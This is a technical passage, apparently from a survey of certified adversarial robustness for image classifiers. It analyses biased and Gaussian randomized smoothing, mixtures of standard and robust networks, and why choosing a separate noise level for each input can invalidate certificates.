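Collecting the terms that contain α gives

K r² + G r − |g(x)| = α (G − K r).

As α grows, the left side stays bounded, so G − K r must shrink to zero and r tends to G/K. Let r₀ now stand for the solution at α = 0, where the left side is zero. If r₀ is below G/K, the solution lies between r₀ and G/K and rises toward G/K. If r₀ is above G/K, the solution falls toward it. Substituting r = G/K into the left side shows that raising α increases the radius exactly when K|g(x)| < 2G².

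With G = 6 and |g(x)| = 1.2, as in the four-pixel example under ℓ∞, the threshold is K = 60.

| Curvature constant K | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | Limit G/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.137 | 0.161 | 0.235 | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| 60 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.084 | 0.076 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

A linear classifier would gain one unit of boundary radius from α = 1, but the network with K = 20 gains about 0.1. The gain is limited because the correction is proportional to the size of the gradient, which starts at G and can fall by K per unit of distance. At a distance of G/K, the correction may have vanished. The sharper proof halves the K r² term, but this does not change the limit.

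The values in the last row fall because of a weakness in the formula. While the network and the oracle agree, the correction cannot weaken the network's answer, so the original radius r₀ remains valid at every α, up to the neighbour radius. A defender can therefore use the larger of r₀ and r, which keeps the certificate at 0.084 in the last row.

If the oracle disagrees, the radius falls to zero at α = |g(x)|/G, where the answer changes, and then rises toward the same limit.

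The ratio |g(x)|/G is also a first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, and it can be badly wrong. For a single number x, the score tanh(5x) changes sign at zero. At x = 0.2 the ratio is 0.36. At x = 1 the slope is only about 0.0009, so the ratio is about 1,100 even though the boundary is 1 away. A bias level of α = 10 would let the oracle overrule the classifier at x = 0.2 but not at x = 1. The score 5x gives the same classifier, but with it the oracle could overrule the classifier at both points.

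So α isn't comparable between score functions either, and on a network it behaves more like a weight than a distance. Bai and colleagues later dropped the gradient from their smoothing formula, partly because the gradient's size at one point doesn't always show how steeply a highly nonlinear network can change nearby. The survey by Anderson and colleagues likewise describes the biased scheme as optimal only up to a first-order approximation of the base classifier.

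### Large α leads to the nearest neighbour

As α grows without limit, the smoothed classifier's prediction for each picture becomes the oracle's, except where the gradient is exactly zero. As σ grows, ordinary Gaussian smoothing tends toward a classifier that gives every picture the same class. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore describe both methods as moving from the base classifier toward a limiting classifier, and they argue that the nearest-neighbour classifier is the better limit.

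The robustness of that limiting classifier depends on how well the classes are separated. In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) prove that if the nearest example of the correct class is closer to the input than every example of another class by at least s, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than s/2 can change the answer.

In ℓ2, the neighbour radius is at least s/2. Its numerator is a difference of two squared distances, which equals the gap between the distances times their sum. By the triangle inequality, that sum is at least the distance between the two examples. For the invented CIFAR-10 distances of 10 and 10.5 used earlier, s/2 is 0.25 and the neighbour radius is 0.37.

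If every pair of pictures from different classes is at least D apart, each stored example has a guaranteed radius of D/2. New pictures get the same guarantee only as the number of stored examples tends to infinity. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of ε this way requires the classes to be at least 2ε√d apart in ℓ2, which is 3.48 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

Hagai and Weiss compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, on 135 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The nearest-neighbour classifier had the higher average accuracy under attack. Building its search index for a CIFAR-10 problem took 0.34 seconds, while training with TRADES took about two hours.

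It also beat almost all of 69 robust models from RobustBench when the attack differed slightly from the one used in training. However, the paper's example of a slight difference replaces the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with an ℓ2 budget of √d · 8/255. This ℓ2 ball is far larger than the original threat model, so a model that fails there may still do well within the budget it was trained for.

The guarantee also depends on the classes not overlapping. Hagai and Weiss cite an earlier analysis that found the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy under attack tends to zero as examples accumulate if classes overlap. A vote among many neighbours avoids this. Hagai and Weiss consider separation realistic at benchmark budgets, which are supposed to preserve the true class. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues casts some doubt on whether a budget of 8/255 does so.

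The loss of ordinary accuracy is a larger practical problem. According to Bai and colleagues, nearest-neighbour classifiers get only about 35% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right when there are ten classes. An adversarially trained network reaches 50% even on attacked pictures. A defender who kept raising α on such a task would replace a good classifier with a poor one.

### Large σ shrinks decision regions

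In the earlier interval example, class A vanished at σ = 1. In d dimensions, a ball-shaped region similarly vanishes once a typical noise vector, of length about σ√d, is longer than the ball's radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) calculates that, in a two-class problem, a ball of radius 1 vanishes at a noise level of 0.651 in three dimensions and 0.141 in fifty.

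All pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie within √d/2 of uniform grey. Mohapatra and colleagues show that if a class's region fits inside that ball, no picture of the class can have a certificate once σ reaches 0.708, whatever the size of the image. Cohen and colleagues did certify pictures with σ = 1, so their networks must assign classes to large areas outside the range of valid pictures. Training on noisy copies, many of which fall outside that range, makes this possible.

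Unbounded regions can shrink too. With two classes, a region that lies on one side of a flat boundary shrinks unless it fills that side, as each region of a linear classifier does.

The classes don't shrink at the same rate. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and smoothed each network with the σ used in its training. The table gives the accuracy on the worst and best classes and two average ℓ2 radii, one that counts the radius of a misclassified image as zero and one that leaves those images out.

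| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average radius, all pictures | Average radius, correct pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

As σ increases, the average over correct pictures keeps rising, but the average over all pictures peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 and then falls, because more pictures get the wrong class. Looking only at the first average would therefore wrongly suggest that more noise is always better. Cats did particularly badly. In one comparison, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while ships, the best class at σ = 1, still had 68%.

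Without noise in training, the collapse toward a constant answer happens at a much lower σ. At σ = 0.5, at least eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had 0% accuracy and the best had 98%. Training on noise doesn't prevent the collapse. Training on 25 noisy copies of each picture instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy from 67% to 78% at σ = 0.12, but only from 22% to 27% at σ = 1. Using 50 copies lowered the worst class's accuracy to 0% at σ = 0.5.

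Biased smoothing with a large α doesn't collapse in this way, since the nearest-neighbour classifier can still return either class. But the choice of stored examples can make it uneven across classes. A class with few or unusual stored examples will be predicted for fewer inputs as α rises.

### The spiral experiment

Anderson and Sojoudi's first test used artificial points arranged in a spiral. The base classifier was a support vector machine, which drew a straight boundary between the two classes. They stored some training points that the base classifier had not used, then raised α from 0 to 10.

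The boundary bent to follow the spiral, which Gaussian smoothing could not have done with a linear classifier. Clean accuracy and the average certified radius both rose, in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and the average radius rose even when misclassified points counted as zero. These radii come from the theorem, so this is the part of the 2022 evidence that concerns certificates. The averages must level off at large α, because the neighbour radius then sets the certificate at every point.

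However, an average radius can mislead. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily large average radius if the certification procedure uses enough noisy copies. Their example has two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 200 noisy copies per picture. The constant classifier averages 0.913, while a classifier that gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every picture averages 0.909.

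Further gains on pictures that are already easy can add a lot to the average radius. Under Gaussian smoothing, raising the vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the radius as raising it from zero to 0.76. Sun and colleagues exploited this by discarding hard pictures during training and giving extra weight to easy ones. They also used a method that pushes the vote on easy pictures even closer to unanimity. Together, these changes produced the highest average radius yet reported on CIFAR-10.

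A constant classifier cannot explain the spiral result, because clean accuracy also rose. The average radius can still rise while individual points lose radius. If five of ten points go from a radius of 0.2 to 0.5 and the other five drop to zero, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.25 while certified accuracy at 0.1 falls by half. Anderson and Sojoudi's sacrificial points lose radius in this way. A plot of certified accuracy against ε at each bias level would show how many there are.

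### The image experiments

In the main image test, the base classifier was a small convolutional network that had to separate handwritten eights from all other digits, with equal numbers of pictures in the two classes. The oracle had only ten stored pictures.

Anderson and Sojoudi raised σ from 0 to 0.5 for Gaussian smoothing and α from 0 to 1,000 for biased smoothing. They measured accuracy on clean images and under ten-step PGD attacks with ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1. A little Gaussian noise improved accuracy under attack, but with more noise accuracy fell quickly to 50%, the same as always predicting one class when the classes are balanced. As α rose, the accuracy of biased smoothing approached that of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which held up well under these attacks.

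They then fixed σ = 0.05 and α = 10, near the bends in the curves, where accuracy was good both with and without an attack. As the attack budget grew from 0 to 3, biased smoothing kept its accuracy for longer than Gaussian smoothing did. Its advantage was larger when they repeated the test with ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ∞ norm, which they attribute to Gaussian smoothing being a poor match for ℓ∞. The same tests on CIFAR-10 led to the same conclusions, though accuracy was lower and more sensitive to attacks. Anderson reproduces the CIFAR-10 curves in a dissertation.

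A bias level of α = 10 is too large to be a believable shift on MNIST, where an entirely black image and an entirely white one are only 28 apart in ℓ2. A level of 1,000 can't be read as a distance between images at all. This causes no error in the computation, because the formula multiplies α by the size of the gradient and never shifts the image. However, the value 10 can't be carried over to another network, score function or norm.

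The attacks are the weakest part of the evidence. Anderson and Sojoudi aimed them at the original network rather than the smoothed classifier, which they acknowledge may partly explain why the nearest-neighbour classifier looked so robust. A perturbation designed to cross the network's boundary is not particularly likely to bring a picture closer to a stored example of the other class. An attacker who knew about the oracle could move the picture directly toward such an example. The measured accuracies may therefore be far above the true robust accuracy, especially at large α.

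A much stronger test was available. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) gives an efficient way to compute the smallest perturbation that changes a nearest-neighbour classifier's answer. The calculation is small with ten stored pictures, and it would have given exact values for the upper end of the α curve. Bai and colleagues later attacked their whole combined system, including the component that sets the balance between its two models.

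The comparison with Gaussian smoothing also has problems. The network's description includes no mention of training on noisy pictures, which smoothing usually needs. At σ = 0.05, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.19. Biased smoothing has no certificate for this ReLU network, so neither method guaranteed robustness at budgets of 0.5 and above.

Both image tasks also had only two classes, as the method requires, so the results don't show the nearest neighbour's low accuracy with ten classes. The experiments support the claim that, on small two-class tasks, raising α improves accuracy under attacks aimed at the base network. They don't show how much of that gain would remain under an attack on the smoothed classifier.

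### Choosing α on held-out data

A defender can choose the bias level as follows:

1. Take the norm and the budget ε from the threat model.
2. Divide the labelled pictures into four separate sets, for training the base classifier, for the oracle's stored examples, for validation and for the final test.
3. For each validation picture, compute the base score, the dual norm of its gradient, the oracle's label and the neighbour radius.
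4. For each candidate α, calculate clean accuracy and certified accuracy at ε.
5. Apply a rule fixed in advance, such as the highest certified accuracy among settings that lose at most one percentage point of clean accuracy.
6. Measure the chosen setting on the test set once.

The fourth step takes little compute, because the quantities from the third step don't depend on α and the defender can try a thousand values without running the network again. For a linear classifier, ε is a natural starting point, since no picture on which both labels are right requires a larger α. For a network, the candidates should span several orders of magnitude, because a flat score can require a very large α.

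If no certificate is available, as with a ReLU network, the fourth step has to use attacks instead. Each attack should target the smoothed classifier at the α being tested, because the best attack at α = 0.1 may work poorly at α = 10. This takes far more computation, so it makes sense to try fewer values of α.

The validation pictures must not be among the stored examples. A stored picture is its own nearest neighbour, so the oracle would always label it correctly, and the largest α would look best. Validating on the base classifier's training pictures makes the oracle look less useful than it is, because the base classifier usually does better on those than on new pictures.

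Settings have to be chosen without the test set because every measured accuracy includes some random error. With 2,000 test pictures and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. If someone compared 20 equally good settings with independent errors, the highest measured accuracy would be about 1.7 points above the true accuracy on average.

Anderson and Sojoudi chose σ = 0.05 and α = 10 from curves measured on the test set. The resulting selection bias is probably small, because neighbouring values of α classify most test images the same way, so their errors are far from independent, and because both methods had the same advantage. Using a validation set would still have removed the doubt with little extra work.

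Tuning α on the wrong data distorts the accuracy estimate but doesn't invalidate a certificate. The proof holds for any α, however it was chosen, as long as the same value applies to every image.

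## How do later methods set the strength of smoothing?

Locally biased smoothing handles only two classes and uses one bias level for every picture. Later methods handle any number of classes by averaging the probabilities of two networks, so the bias level becomes a mixing weight. Some also choose the strength of smoothing separately for each picture, which can easily invalidate the certificate.

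### From two classes to many

With many classes, the standard model has a score gᵢ(x) for each class i, and the oracle needs a score hᵢ(x) for each class too. In *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi begin by applying the two-class formula to every class separately:

gᵢ(x) + γ · hᵢ(x) · ‖∇gᵢ(x)‖∗,

where γ is their symbol for the bias level. A class with a steep score can then win even if both models consider it unlikely. Suppose γ = 1, and both models give class A a score of 0.7 and class B a score of 0.1. If the gradient norm is 1 for A and 20 for B, the smoothed scores are 1.4 for A and 2.1 for B. Dividing each score by 1 + γ‖∇gᵢ(x)‖∗ turns it into a weighted average of the two models' scores and restores the right order, 0.7 against 0.1.

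They also replace the nearest-neighbour oracle, which is too inaccurate on ten-class tasks, with a robust neural network. The nearest neighbour returned only +1 or −1, so the gradient factor had to set the size of the correction. It no longer has to, because the size of the network's output already reflects how strongly the network favours each class.

Bai and colleagues therefore tested four factors: the gradient norm of each class, the gradient norm of the predicted class only, the ratio of the two networks' gradient norms, and the constant 1. The constant gave the best combinations of clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD attacks. It also did best with other network architectures and under an ℓ2 attack.

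They explain that an attacker can exploit a gradient factor, because the formula then relies most on the standard network at points where its gradient happens to be small. Using a constant also takes less computation, since the formula with the gradient factor needs one gradient for every class.

### The bias level becomes a mixing weight

With the constant 1, the smoothed score of class i is

(gᵢ(x) + γhᵢ(x)) / (1 + γ) = (1 − w) · gᵢ(x) + w · hᵢ(x), where w = γ / (1 + γ).

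A bias level of γ = 1 gives both networks equal weight, γ = 4 gives the robust network a weight of 0.8, and γ = 9 gives it 0.9. The classifier no longer contains the dual norm, so w, unlike α, means the same thing under every threat model. The norm still determines which attacks the robust network should withstand, and it still appears in the certificate.

The method averages probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, rather than the raw scores (logits) used to compute them. Raw scores have no upper limit, so an attacked standard network could override a robust one even with a small weight. Suppose there are two classes and the robust network has weight w = 0.8. Under attack, the standard network scores the wrong class 30 higher, and the robust network scores the right class 3 higher. Averaging the raw scores puts the wrong class ahead by 0.2 · 30 − 0.8 · 3 = 3.6. With probabilities, the standard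 network can contribute at most 0.2 to the wrong class's lead. The robust network's raw lead of 3 corresponds to a probability gap of 0.905, which contributes 0.8 · 0.905 = 0.72 to the right class, so the right class stays ahead.

The mixed classifier outputs the logarithm of the averaged probabilities. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the predicted class, but it lets standard attack programs, which are designed for raw scores, work properly. Without it, the classifier might look robust only because the attacks used poor gradients.

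### The margin that protects the mixture

Let y be the robust network's predicted class at x, and let i be any other class. At an altered picture x + δ, the mixture's lead for y over i is

(1 − w)(g_y − gᵢ) + w(h_y − hᵢ).

The difference g_y − gᵢ cannot be below −1, because both terms are probabilities. If the robust network's gap h_y − hᵢ is at least (1 − w)/w, the mixture's lead is therefore at least

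−(1 − w) + w · (1 − w)/w = 0.

If the robust network's margin for class y stays above (1 − w)/w throughout a ball, the mixture returns class y everywhere in that ball, whatever the standard network outputs. The margin must be strictly greater than (1 − w)/w to rule out a tie.

| Bias level γ | Mixing weight w | Margin the robust network needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
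| 9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

When w is below 0.5, the required margin exceeds 1, which is impossible because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Relaxing the requirement would take more knowledge of the standard network, since an attacker might make that network put all its probability on class i.

### How mixing shrinks the certified radius

The usual Lipschitz argument turns the margin into a radius, except that the gap may shrink only to (1 − w)/w instead of to zero. If each of the robust network's class probabilities has Lipschitz constant Lip in the norm of the threat model, the certified radius is

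R = (gap − (1 − w)/w) / (2 · Lip),

where the gap is the one between the top class and the runner-up at x. With a gap of 0.6, the robust network on its own has a radius of 0.6 / (2 · Lip) = 0.3/Lip. At w = 0.8, the radius falls to (0.6 − 0.25) / (2 · Lip) = 0.175/Lip.

| Robust network's gap | w = 1 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.8 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.150/Lip | 0.094/Lip | 0.025/Lip | none |
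| 0.6 | 0.300/Lip | 0.244/Lip | 0.175/Lip | 0.086/Lip |
| 0.9 | 0.450/Lip | 0.394/Lip | 0.325/Lip | 0.236/Lip |

Mixing costs the same amount of radius at every gap, so pictures on which the robust network is unsure lose their certificates first.

The certificate for a linear classifier under locally biased smoothing could exceed the base classifier's radius, but the certificate for a mixture of a standard and a robust network can never exceed the robust network's, because the proof assumes nothing about the standard network. The mixture also gets no certificate on images that the robust network misclassifies, even if the mixture classifies them correctly. Mixing can therefore improve clean accuracy, but it can increase the number of certified images only in comparisons that hold clean accuracy fixed.

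*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* makes that comparison in ℓ2, with a Gaussian-smoothed network as the robust model. Smoothed probabilities have a known ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of about 0.80/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The paper compares a mixture of a heavily smoothed network and an accurate standard network with a single smoothed network that uses less noise and has the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When certified radii are computed from the Lipschitz constant, the mixture certifies more images than the single network at large radii and fewer at small ones.

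This advantage did not survive a sharper certificate. For Gaussian smoothing, the paper also proves the radius

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(w · p_A) − Φ⁻¹(w · p_B + 1 − w)),

where p_A and p_B are the smoothed network's two highest averages. The formula gives larger radii to both classifiers, but more of the rival's pictures than the mixture's were certified. The explanation offered is that smoothed networks are often right but unconfident after a large perturbation, while a mixture needs confidence.

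The formula itself may be partly responsible. It cannot give a radius above σΦ⁻¹(w), or 0.84σ at w = 0.8, however confident the smoothed network is. The worst-case bounds for Gaussian noise lead to a better result. After a perturbation δ, the top average is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The mixture is safe while these differ by more than (1 − w)/w. If p_B = 1 − p_A, this gives

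R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2w))),

which has no such cap. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and w = 0.8, the Lipschitz formula certifies 0.110, the paper's Gaussian formula 0.179 and this one 0.261. The smoothed network alone has a radius of 0.421.

### Choosing the weight from the robust network's confidence

The threshold (1 − w)/w also determines which of the robust network's mistakes the standard network can correct. If the standard network assigns nearly all its probability to the right class, it corrects any mistake where the robust network scores the wrong class higher by a margin of less than about (1 − w)/w. A good weight therefore puts the threshold above the margins of the robust network's mistakes on clean pictures and below the margins of its correct answers under attack.

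These two groups differ enough for this to work. Bai and colleagues measured the gaps for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 83.5% clean accuracy. The gap had a median of 0.93 and a mean of 0.77 on attacked pictures that the network still classified correctly, and a median of 0.38 and a mean of 0.43 on clean pictures that it got wrong. At w = 0.8, the threshold of 0.25 is below the median for mistakes, so most mistakes remain. At w = 0.6, the threshold of 0.67 is above that median and still well below the median for correct answers under attack.

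Raising w past 0.5 quickly increased accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on the whole mixture from near zero to over 30%, about two-thirds of what the robust network achieved alone. Clean accuracy fell much more slowly. Changing w needs no retraining, whereas TRADES needs a new network for each balance between the two accuracies. A mixture of two TRADES networks, one trained without the robustness term and one with the usual setting, also did better than TRADES networks trained at settings in between.

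They also report that in a separate benchmark, which tested mixed classifiers on attacks from outside the threat model used in training, the mixture was more robust than its own robust network. That would be useful to a defender who is unsure of the norm, but it is again a result about attacks and has not been proved.

### Adaptive smoothing

A small weight w would work best for clean pictures and a large one for attacked pictures that fool the standard network, but a fixed weight has to be the same for both. In adaptive smoothing, Bai and colleagues train a third network to choose w(x) for each picture from the internal features of the other two networks.

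If the attack balls of different pictures don't overlap, some function w(x) provably makes the mixture right whenever either network is right. The function in the proof uses the picture's true class, so the theorem shows that such a function exists but gives no way to find one.

An attacker can also target the mixing network and try to lower w(x), which hands the decision to the vulnerable standard network. The training therefore has to include strong attacks, as this test on CIFAR-100 shows:

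| Attacks used to train the mixing network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD without the mixing network's gradients | Under AutoAttack | Under AutoAttack that also tries to lower w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without the mixing network's gradients | 84.0% | 40.0% | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| PGD with full gradients | 84.0% | 39.8% | 26.4% | 26.2% |
| Two of AutoAttack's components | 80.9% | 39.3% | 32.9% | 32.8% |

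All three versions look equally robust under the weakest attack, but their accuracies differ by more than nine percentage points under AutoAttack. The robust network alone had 69.2% clean accuracy and 37.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

With a stronger robust network, adaptive smoothing reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. When Bai and colleagues submitted the paper, this was the second-highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench, and the clean accuracy was ten points higher than that of any other listed model. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since Bunzel found a best accuracy under attack of 44.8% there in July 2026.

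The 38.7% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing has no certified accuracy at this budget because the adversarially trained network has no proved Lipschitz constant and the mixing weight w(x) is unconstrained. Bai and colleagues estimate the constant with an attack-like search, which can miss the steepest direction and return too small a value, making the radius too large. A certificate also requires a lower limit on w(x), such as 0.8. The radius is then the same as for a weight fixed at that limit, because a larger w only reduces the margin required. The certified results in the paper all use fixed weights, Gaussian smoothing and the ℓ2 norm.

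### MixedNUTS and later mixtures

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, return to a fixed weight and instead widen the difference between the robust network's confident and unconfident answers. The method needs no training, only a short search:

1. Give the standard network's predicted class probability 1 and every other class 0, so that its overconfidence under attack no longer matters.
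2. Attack the robust network and save its raw scores on the attacked pictures that it still classifies correctly. Save its scores on the clean pictures that it gets wrong, too.
3. Standardize the scores, push the low ones toward zero, raise the results to a power and rescale them. Three numbers control this transformation.
4. For each candidate setting, find the threshold that a chosen share of the correct answers under attack still exceeds, for example 98.5%. If the threshold is q, the weight is w = 1/(1 + q).
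5. Keep the setting that leaves the fewest clean mistakes above the threshold, since the standard network cannot correct those.

The search over 512 settings takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. The attack takes longer, about an hour for 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures on one graphics processor. With the same two base networks on CIFAR-100, the methods compare as follows:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
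|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.2% | 38.7% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.1% | 41.8% |

MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robustness, a much better trade-off than that of adaptive smoothing, which gains 10 points and loses 4. On ImageNet, it made 12% fewer errors than the robust network on clean inputs and 2.6% more under attack. These tests used versions of AutoAttack that targeted the complete mixture.

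Bai and colleagues note that the margin certificate still applies after the transformation. But a transformation that widens the gaps can also make the probabilities steeper, so a defender has to recompute the Lipschitz constant for the transformed network, and the certified radius may not grow.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, apply the same average to two larger models. Each is a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router sets the weight given to each of several specialized networks. They keep the robust model's weight in the average at 0.5 or more, derive robustness bounds for the combined model, and then train both models together.

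In the first experiment, accuracy under attack depended heavily on which part of the model the attack targeted. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained mixture of experts kept 52.5% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack on the whole model. When the attack targeted only the experts, accuracy fell to 3.1%, even though the whole model received the altered images in both cases. The attack on the whole model had missed most of the successful perturbations. Improved training raised accuracy under the whole-model PGD attack from 53.7% to 69.1%, and attacks on the experts or the router alone did not reduce it further.

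*CEAR* (2026) combines several networks trained on noisy pictures and extends the randomized-smoothing certificate to their vote. It reports higher certified accuracy on average at larger radii. It also adds noise to the networks' scores to hinder gradient-based attacks, so the fact that it resists those attacks is weak evidence that it is robust.

### Why a separate noise level for each picture voids the certificate

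Ordinary Gaussian smoothing has the same problem as a fixed mixing weight. Heavy noise can give a large radius to a picture far from any decision boundary, but it causes a picture close to a boundary to be misclassified. One apparent fix is to try several noise levels on each test picture and report the largest radius.

Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing Using Quasiconcave Optimization*, choose σ for each image efficiently. They found that for about 98% of CIFAR-10 images and over 90% of ImageNet images, the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) rises to a single peak and then falls as σ increases. A program can therefore find the best σ for these images by repeatedly halving the search range and keeping the half toward which the radius rises. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.5, this search increased the average certified radius from 0.538 to 0.658.

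But the standard proof requires the same noise at x and x + δ, and a deployed system that repeats the search at x + δ may choose a different σ. Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson's *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks* states that replacing σ with σ(x) in the usual formula does not give a valid radius.

The failure occurs with the earlier one-dimensional classifier, which outputs A between −0.5 and 0.5 and B elsewhere. Suppose the system can use σ = 0.1 or σ = 1 and picks whichever gives the larger radius.

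| Input | With σ = 0.1 | With σ = 1 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, radius 0.49 | B, radius 0.30 | A |
| 0.3 | A, radius 0.20 | B, radius 0.34 | B |

The system certifies answer A for every input within 0.49 of zero, yet it answers B at 0.3. Each radius in the table is correct for a classifier that always uses that noise level. Choosing between the noise levels for each input creates a new classifier, and neither radius applies to it. The average radii that Kung and Chen report are therefore not guarantees for a deployed system unless it also keeps σ constant throughout each certified region.

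### Dual Randomized Smoothing

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* certifies the choice of σ as well as the predicted class. If σ(x) is constant within a distance R_σ of the picture, and the classifier smoothed at that level has a certified radius R_c, then the prediction cannot change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Every altered picture within that distance gets the same noise level, so the standard proof still applies. In the one-dimensional example, the system switches to σ = 1 at about 0.19, so the valid radius at zero is 0.19, not 0.49.

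This is consistent with the result of Súkeník and colleagues that σ can vary only slightly between inputs. Their limit applies to certificates that cover points with a different σ, and Dual Randomized Smoothing never certifies such a point.

A neural network's choice of σ might change after a tiny perturbation, so the method smooths that choice too:

1. Add Gaussian noise of a fixed level to many copies of the picture. A network called the variance estimator votes for one of a short list of values of σ.
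2. Compute the certified radius of this vote, R_σ.
3. Smooth the classifier with the winning σ, and compute its predicted class and radius R_c.
4. Return the class with the smaller radius.

Either certificate could fail because of unlucky sampling, so the method divides the allowed failure probability between them. With 100,000 noisy copies in each vote and a total failure probability of 0.1%, this reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. The first step uses a noise level at least as large as every value on the list, so that the largest radius the estimator's vote can certify is no smaller than the classifier's.

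To train the estimator, the researchers compute each training picture's radius at every σ on the list and label the picture with the σ that gives the largest radius. A rough estimate of the radius from 100 noisy copies is enough. A diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) cleans the pictures before the networks classify them.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher than that of earlier input-dependent methods at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 48%. The paper also reports gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet, at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than with ordinary smoothing. Unlike *ANCER*, the method doesn't need to store the regions it has certified.

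The estimator can also choose between several existing smoothed classifiers instead of between noise levels. Its role is then similar to that of the mixing network in adaptive smoothing, but it comes with a proof that small perturbations cannot change its choice. The proof covers ℓ2 perturbations, so the certified radius against ℓ∞ attacks is still smaller by a factor of √d.

### Lipschitz standard-deviation networks

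Bergstrom and colleagues, also in 2025, let σ(x) vary continuously but limit how fast it can change. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian with mean zero and has the same strength in every pixel.
- The noise level σ(x) never falls below a minimum, σ_min.
- σ(x) has a known ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, s.
- Every smoothed class score stays between p_min and 1 − p_min, for some tiny p_min.

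A designer can enforce all four, for example by limiting the weights of the network that computes σ(x). The certified ℓ2 radius is then

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2L), where L = (1 + 2sC) / σ_min.

Here C depends only on p_min and the number of pixels, d. If σ(x) is constant, s is zero and the formula becomes the standard one. R depends on Φ⁻¹, like the standard radius but unlike the radii of some earlier input-dependent methods, so very confident votes give a larger R.

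They tested the method only on MNIST, against ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They report that it matched the clean accuracy of the lower noise levels and, at large radii, the certified accuracy of σ = 1. Certifying an image took 9.29 milliseconds, compared with 9.24 for ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5.

The reported settings, σ_min = 0.65, p_min = 10⁻⁷ and s = 0.5, are hard to reconcile with those curves. For MNIST's 784 pixels, C is about 21.6, so L is about 35. Since Φ⁻¹ cannot exceed 5.2 at this p_min, no image could have a radius above 0.15, which is far too small to match σ = 1 at large radii. The curves can agree with the theorem only if the trained network's actual Lipschitz constant was much lower than 0.5.

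To keep L within 10% of 1/σ_min, s would have to be about 0.002. σ could then differ by only 0.02 between two digits at an ℓ2 distance of 10, so the method would behave almost like ordinary smoothing at a single level near 0.65, which the comparison did not include. The restriction is tighter for larger images because C grows roughly like √(d/2), to about 39 for CIFAR-10 and 274 for ImageNet. Súkeník and colleagues found the same difficulty in a different form.

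The theorem also doesn't cover biased smoothing, because it assumes that the noise has mean zero. Bergstrom and colleagues leave nonzero means to future work. A shift that varied continuously with the picture would also require a bound on how fast it changes. Locally biased smoothing of a linear classifier doesn't need this bound, because its shift is constant within each certified region.
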